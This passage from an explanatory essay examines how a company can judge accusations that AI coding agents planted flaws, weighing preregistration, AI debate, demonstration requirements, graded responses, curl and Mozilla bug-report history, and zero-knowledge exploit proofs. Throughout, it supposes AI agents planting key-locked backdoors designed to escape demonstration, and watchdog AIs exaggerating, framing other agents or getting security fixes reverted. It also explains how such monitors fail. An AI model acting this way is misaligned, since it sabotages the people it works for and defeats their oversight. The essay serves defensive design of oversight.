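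The company can take away most of the analyst's freedom by making it choose one analysis before it sees the data. The analyst writes down its answers to the eight questions, and the company stores them where the analyst can't change them. Only this registered analysis counts as the result, so if the agents are equally good, the chance of a falsely favourable finding is 2.5%, however many others the analyst tries afterwards.

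Registration also gives the judge something to run. A program can apply the stored plan to the data and compare its answer with the one in the report. If the two answers differ, the analyst has to explain why.

The protection fails if the analyst has already seen the data, because the analyst can then register an analysis it knows will work. So the company should release the data only after receiving the plan. It can also call the agents "A" and "B" in the records and reveal their names at the end, though an AI analyst might recognise an agent from the style of its code. A plan can still address the wrong question, so somebody other than the analyst should approve it.

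Many worthwhile discoveries are surprises that nobody could have registered in advance. A company that ignored all unplanned findings would miss these discoveries, so it would do better to treat each such finding as a suggestion and test it on new data.

### Independent replication

Suppose the company runs a second trial of the two agents on new tasks, using the analysis from the report. If the agents are equally good, the new trial has a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring the new agent. If the new agent really is better, and the trial is large enough to detect the difference 80% of the time, a judge who began at 50% should update as follows:

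after a success: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.025) ≈ 97%

after a failure: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.975) ≈ 17%

A failed replication thus lowers the probability a good deal, because the company knows roughly how often its trial would detect a real improvement. It often has no such estimate for an exploit attempt, so a failed exploit is often weak evidence that code is safe. A trial with too few tasks would usually fail even if the new agent were better, so the company could conclude little from its failure.

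Replication tests whether the conclusion is true but doesn't show whether the analyst was honest. This hardly matters for the company's decision. The larger problem is that many conclusions can't be replicated in time. Testing a claim about how a future AI system will behave may have to wait until the system exists, when a mistake could already be dangerous.

A company can copy the design of *Many Analysts* by asking 29 AI analysts the same question, for far less than 61 people would cost. The AI analysts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they are copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AIs that do research share weights, training and data, that studies share assumptions and methods, and that human researchers share biases. People who overlook what is shared can reach a badly wrong overall judgement even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

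For example, suppose each of five studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 1 in 20. A company should therefore use models from different developers and have at least one team collect its own data.

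### Debate between AIs

In a structured debate, one AI defends a conclusion, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Geoffrey Irving, Bowkis's co-author on the paper, proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't do the research can still follow the dispute.

A debate suits the 256 analyses quite well. The attacker only has to point out that the difference disappears when the first month is put back. The judge can check this by running that one analysis, which exposes an omission the judge would never have found in the report. The defender must then justify leaving the month out, though whether the justification is good enough remains a matter of opinion.

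In principle, a judge can settle disputes about long arguments in the same way. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The attacker says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the judge can check that step even if the whole argument would take months to read.

This works only if the attacker knows where the error is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

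0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The conclusion therefore has less than a 50% chance of following from the argument. But the defender can show that any step the attacker picks is almost certainly sound, so an honest attacker loses the debate even though its doubts are justified. The judge could refuse to accept any long argument, but would then also reject correct ones, including much good science.

Someone who suspects a fault in a 1,000-line program can run the whole program. If it carries out a stranger's command, the judge doesn't need to know which line is to blame. A research argument can't be tested as a whole this way, so the attacker has to find the faulty step.

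The discussions in *TASTE* give a small reason for caution about the simpler cases too. They were friendly conversations between people, without an attacker or a judge, so they aren't a test of AI debate. But people who talked through a disagreement came no closer, on average, to colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately. Two AIs may likewise persuade a judge of a conclusion that another pair would have persuaded the judge to reject. A company can check for this by repeating the debate several times with different judges and swapping the sides the AIs defend. If the winning side changes from one debate to the next, the verdict is weak evidence about the research.

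## What human judges can do with incomplete proof

A company could avoid endless arguments by considering only accusations that come with a demonstration. It would then have to dismiss the charge against the AI analyst's report, however well founded, because nobody can run a report the way they can run code. Whether that loss is acceptable depends largely on how many false alarms people would otherwise have to investigate.

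### Five true accusations among 1,700

Suppose a company's coding agents make 10,000 changes in a year, 10 of which contain a planted flaw. The company's watchdog AI catches 49% of planted flaws and wrongly accuses 17% of honest changes, the rates Quesma gives for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the BinaryAudit benchmark. The judge then receives

true accusations: 10 × 0.49 = 4.9

false accusations: 9,990 × 0.17 ≈ 1,698

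Only about 1 accusation in 350 is true. A judge who spends half an hour on each would need 850 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to find five planted flaws. A judge who has just dismissed 300 false alarms may not examine the next accusation very carefully.

A watchdog AI that caught all 10 planted flaws would barely help, because 99.4% of its accusations would still be false. At the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 0.05% for half of the accusations to be true. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) argues in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that AI-reported vulnerabilities in general have the same problem, because even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false positives when the thing it looks for is rare. Dolan-Gavitt's remedy is to hide a secret of the kind Antiproof uses and check it with ordinary code.

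A demonstration requirement works in this way, but it also lets through accusations about honest mistakes, since an exploit works equally well on those. Suppose 50 of the 1,698 accusations against honest changes identify a real, accidental vulnerability, the watchdog AI can exploit 40% of real flaws (the rate Ulysses achieved when given public descriptions), and the success check wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 harmless changes.

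| What the accused change contains | Accusations without the requirement | Accusations with it |
|---|---|---|
| A planted flaw | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| An exploitable honest mistake | 50 | 20 |
| Nothing harmful | 1,648 | 1.6 |

The judge now has about 24 accusations to read instead of 1,703, and nearly all of them describe something worth fixing. But only about 1 in 12 concerns a planted flaw, so a judge who treated every working exploit as proof of sabotage would usually be wrong. The result also depends on a good success check. If the check accepted 5% of harmless changes, 82 of them would reach the judge.

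Under the requirement, the judge misses about three of the five true accusations. The misses are systematic and are likely to include any key-locked backdoor, any storage bucket that is still empty, and any flaw that depends on a component the company hasn't installed yet.

### What happened to bug reports

Open-source projects have faced this problem on a large scale. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 and spent over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then AI made it easy to write a plausible report. LWN, a Linux news site, describes what Stenberg tried before giving up. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but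 not enough.

These filters targeted the reporter rather than the flaw. curl ended the payments on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It returned to the reporting platform HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had stopped by April. Almost every report now involved AI, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, at least matching the level of 2024. The models improved a great deal in the same months, so it's unclear how much the end of the rewards contributed. Stenberg also notes that AI-written reports now often include a good reproducer, a program that triggers the fault, which used to take the reporter a lot of work.

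Good reports were exhausting too. In May, curl was getting more than one a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover.

Two later cases show how far a reproducer can help a judge. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading files to it. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the error. curl's security team confirmed the error within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, although Stenberg thought a real attack would most likely cause only a crash.

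In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all with reproducers. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected 4. So 91% of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11% identified one that mattered for security. Some of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level. The reproducers proved that a fault was present, but the maintainers still had to decide whether it was exploitable, often for strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

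GitHub kept its bug bounty but changed the rules in May 2026. It now wants a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker would gain, and treats a report that only describes what a flaw "could lead to" as incomplete. If a report of a harmless weakness still leads to a fix, the researcher gets GitHub merchandise instead of money. In July, GitHub (2026) also limited people without a track record to a handful of reports. It raised the reward for a critical flaw to at least $30,000 for proven researchers, compared with $10,000 for everyone else.

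Such a rule suits a company that wants to know what attackers can do today. But almost every accusation of delayed harm concerns what a flaw could lead to. Under GitHub's standard, a judge would dismiss the accusation about the storage bucket until the bucket held something worth stealing.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be useful. The results improved when Mozilla let newer models write and run test cases and discard suspected bugs they couldn't reproduce. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It credits both the better models and the better test system, but doesn't separate their effects.

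Mozilla generally doesn't ask for an exploit. It rates a bug as high severity if a memory-error detector reports one of several dangerous kinds of crash, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Its engineers think this makes them less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug and leaves them more time to fix others. When testing whether an attacker could escape from the browser's internal sandbox, Mozilla lets the model alter the code inside the sandbox, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. A judge of delayed harm could make a similar allowance by putting a fake contract in the empty bucket.

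### The queue after the demonstration

Human review is still needed even when there are demonstrations. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, or 17%, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review "the rate limiting step". The company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, more than half of them without outside review, and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed.

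The next delay is in repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. A company can avoid most of this work by reverting a suspect change before other code depends on it.

The 94.2%, like curl's 91%, needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because ordinary use never reaches the code. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A watchdog AI whose reported flaws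 are nearly always real may still exaggerate how much they matter.

### How a watchdog AI differs from a bug reporter

People who report bugs seldom claim that somebody planted them. Maintainers can fix the code without deciding whether the bug was deliberate, so they have learned very little about judging intent from bug-reporting programmes. Missing a report is also less serious when the bug is accidental, since other researchers often find the same one. A planted flaw may be hard enough to find that nobody reports it a second time.

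A watchdog AI may also have a stronger reason to exaggerate. At curl, the hope of a large reward led people to label every report critical. A watchdog AI has the same incentive if developers train it by rewarding each accusation a judge upholds, and it may learn to persuade judges instead of finding flaws. In the worst case, it could plant a flaw itself and blame the coding agent.

A penalty for rejected accusations helps with the exaggeration. Suppose the watchdog AI gains 1 point when a judge upholds an accusation and loses c points when a judge rejects it. If it expects the judge to uphold an accusation with probability p, accusing is worthwhile when

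p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty c is zero, the watchdog AI should accuse every change. If c = 1/9, it should accuse a change once it is 10% confident, and if c = 9, only once it is 90% confident. A company whose judges are overwhelmed can raise c, but the watchdog will then leave some true suspicions unreported. The formula also rewards the watchdog for agreeing with the judge, which is the same as being right only if the judge is reliable. A success check that neither AI can influence is therefore more valuable here than in an ordinary bug bounty.

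### The case for a strict rule, and what it would miss

Under a strict rule, the company ignores any accusation without a demonstration. This keeps the judge's reading manageable, makes the accuser do most of the work, and gives eloquent accusers no advantage. It protects honest coding agents as well as judges. The alternative is to rely on opinion, and TASTE found that people's opinions of research proposals often agreed little better than chance. Asking for an exploit is also reasonable with current models.

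However, a strict rule gives a saboteur a reason to cause harm that nobody can demonstrate. A coding agent that wanted to give outsiders access would choose a key-locked backdoor over a plain one. An AI that could choose between jobs might write misleading research instead of bad code.

This shift doesn't require any AI to plan it. Imagine 100 agents that plant flaws in their work, and a watchdog AI that can demonstrate the flaws of only 50 of them. Each year the company catches and withdraws 40% of the remaining agents in that group and none of the others. After three years, 50 × 0.6³ ≈ 11 of the group remain, along with all 50 others. Agents whose sabotage can't be demonstrated have gone from 50% of the total to 82%, and the company's falling number of proven accusations makes its agents look safer than they are. Training has a similar effect if it punishes only sabotage that can be demonstrated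 to a judge.

A company can close part of this gap by accepting more kinds of demonstration. It could let the accuser replace a public key in a test copy, change the clock or fill an empty bucket, as long as the judge checks that nothing else has changed. It could also ban practices such as passing untrusted text to the shell, so that the accuser only has to prove that the code breaks the rule. Neither measure helps with research conclusions.

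The company should also measure what the rule makes it miss. It can plant 50 harmless imitation backdoors of several kinds and count how many the watchdog AI both reports and demonstrates. If the watchdog demonstrates 20 of 25 plain backdoors and none of 25 key-locked ones, the company knows which kinds it misses, at least among those its own testers can think of. Investigating a random sample of the dismissed accusations would be less informative, because about 3 in 1,700 are true and a sample of 50 would probably contain none of them.

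### Matching the response to the proof

A graded rule is another option. The company hears accusations without a full demonstration, but the more costly or permanent the response, the more of the five links the accuser has to prove. Let C be the cost of acting on a false accusation and H the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the accusation is true satisfies

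pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H)

Suppose reverting an honest change wastes $500 and leaving a planted flaw costs $100,000. The company should then revert the change if p, the chance that the accusation is true, is above 0.5%. Each of the 1,703 accusations has only a 0.29% chance of being true, so an accusation alone doesn't justify reverting. Suppose the accuser must also name a path from an outsider's input to the flaw, and this removes 90% of the false accusations and 10% of the true ones. Then p rises to about 2.5%, which is enough to justify reverting.

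Withdrawing a model costs far more. If it costs $20 million, and leaving a model that sometimes plants flaws in service costs $5 million, the threshold is 80%. A graded rule for the upload service might look like this:

| Response | What the accuser must show |
|---|---|
| Hold the change for a closer look | The exact lines or setting, and what would set off the harm |
| Revert the change | Presence, and a plausible path for an outsider's input |
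| Shut down a live service | A working exploit against a faithful copy of it |
| Keep the agent away from sensitive code | Several proven flaws, or one that is hard to explain innocently |
| Retrain or withdraw the model | Strong evidence of intent, such as replays with changed facts, reviewed by people independent of the watchdog AI's developer |

Under this rule, the judge could remove the maintenance route as soon as someone pointed out the lines, and close the bucket after one outside request succeeded. Neither result would be enough to withdraw the coding agent.

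The bottom rows are harder to defend if the possible harm is very large. If H rises from $5 million to $1 billion, the threshold for withdrawing the model falls from 80% to 2%, so a company following the formula could withdraw a useful model over a weak accusation. The estimate of H is often little more than a guess, and a watchdog AI that learned this could exaggerate the danger. A temporary measure is usually better in such a case. While it runs the replays, the company can move the agent to harmless work, which lowers both C and H.

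Even easy responses aren't always safe. One of the 45 reports to curl had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. A watchdog AI could deliberately report a security fix as a vulnerability so that the company reverts it and restores the original flaw. Before reverting a change, the judge should check what the change was for and run the same tests on the old version.

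A graded rule also gives the judge more to read than a strict one. In the example above, requiring a path still leaves about 174 accusations to review. Most companies could review that many, but a company that makes a million code changes a year might have to require demonstrations for everything except its most sensitive code.

### Keeping a working exploit from spreading

Every demonstration rule encourages watchdog AIs to produce exploits, and anyone who obtains one can use it until the company has fixed the flaw. Exploits can leak through ordinary office systems such as email. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that curl left GitHub's reporting system partly because it emailed the full text of each report, with no way to turn this off. curl later chose to handle its less serious vulnerabilities in public, starting on 26 October 2026, because its maintainers needed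 the help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time, and still keeps serious flaws private.

A judge can reduce the risk from a demonstration exploit by asking that it run only a harmless command, keeping it on the test machine, and deleting it once the vulnerability is fixed. The accused coding agent shouldn't be able to read the exploit. A minimal test case is often enough, and it saves an attacker less work than a finished exploit would.

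Sometimes an accuser wants to put an accusation on record before it is safe to publish. Anthropic does this with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a document. Even a small change to the document gives a different hash, and it is practically impossible to recover a long, unpredictable document from its hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that each document includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash, of the proof of concept. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the text is the same.

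A watchdog AI could use a hash to show that it didn't change its story after hearing the coding agent's defence, though the hash wouldn't show whether the accusation is true. It should send the hash to someone independent at once, because the dates on Anthropic's list come from the company's own records.

### Proving a flaw without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can do that. It convinces a judge that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the evidence. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced early demonstrations for software flaws by teams under the companies Galois and Trail of Bits. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, then applied the method to well-known programs. In outline, it has four steps:

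1. The accuser and the judge agree on the program and the type of flaw, such as writing outside reserved memory. Both are public.
2. Cheesecloth, the researchers' software, turns the program into a huge list of additions and multiplications that reproduces a run step by step. Two extra values record whether the run broke the machine's rules and whether the flaw occurred.
3. The accuser runs the program on the secret exploit and fills in all the numbers.
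4. A cryptographic protocol lets the judge check that the numbers are consistent, that the run was valid and that the flaw occurred. The judge doesn't see the numbers themselves.

The fourth step relies on tags that stop the accuser from changing a number later. For each secret number x, the accuser holds x and a tag t. The judge holds two other secret numbers, k and Δ, and a preliminary exchange has arranged that

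t = k + Δx

In a toy version with x = 3, k = 20 and Δ = 7, the tag is t = 20 + 7 × 3 = 41. To pretend that x was 4, the accuser would need the tag 48, but can't calculate it without knowing Δ. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum, since t₁ + t₂ = (k₁ + k₂) + Δ(x₁ + x₂), so the judge can follow an addition without seeing either number. Multiplications need a further check and account for much of the work. At the end, the accuser reveals only the values that show a valid run and a flaw.

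Cuéllar and colleagues proved three flaws that were already public, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL:

| Program | Steps in the run | Multiplications | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 27 million | 4 minutes | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

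The proofs do show the judge the type of flaw and an upper limit on the length of the run. For OpenSSL, the researchers also had to mark where passwords enter the program and where data is sent to the network, and a judge has to inspect these marks to know what the proof means. But the proof doesn't directly reveal that Heartbleed involves "heartbeat" messages, or which check is missing.

Other researchers have removed some of the limits. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023), Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues proved exploits against compiled programs without needing the source code. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a survey of proof systems for the blockchain Ethereum, describes how someone could keep a series of transactions secret while proving that it drains an account.

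For the maintenance route, a watchdog AI could prove this statement:

there is a request r and a date d before 2030 such that the changed service, given r on date d, passes text from r to the shell

The judge can't see the input and so can't notice if it is absurd. Without a limit on d, the proof might depend on a date in the year 9000. The method can't help with a key-locked backdoor, since an accuser without the key has no working request to hide.

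This kind of secrecy is rarely worth the trouble inside one company, because whoever repairs the flaw has to see it anyway. It is more useful when the judge and the repairer are different people. For example, a company could convince a regulator or a sceptical customer that a supplier's product is dangerous while the supplier is still working on a fix.

The judge also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Nguyen (2022), in *00*, found a bug in one implementation of PLONK, a zero-knowledge proof system. An attacker could exploit the fact that anything multiplied by zero is zero to forge a proof that every verifier running that code would have accepted. A judge who can safely hold the exploit should prefer to run it in a sandbox, because that relies less on complicated mathematics that could contain mistakes.
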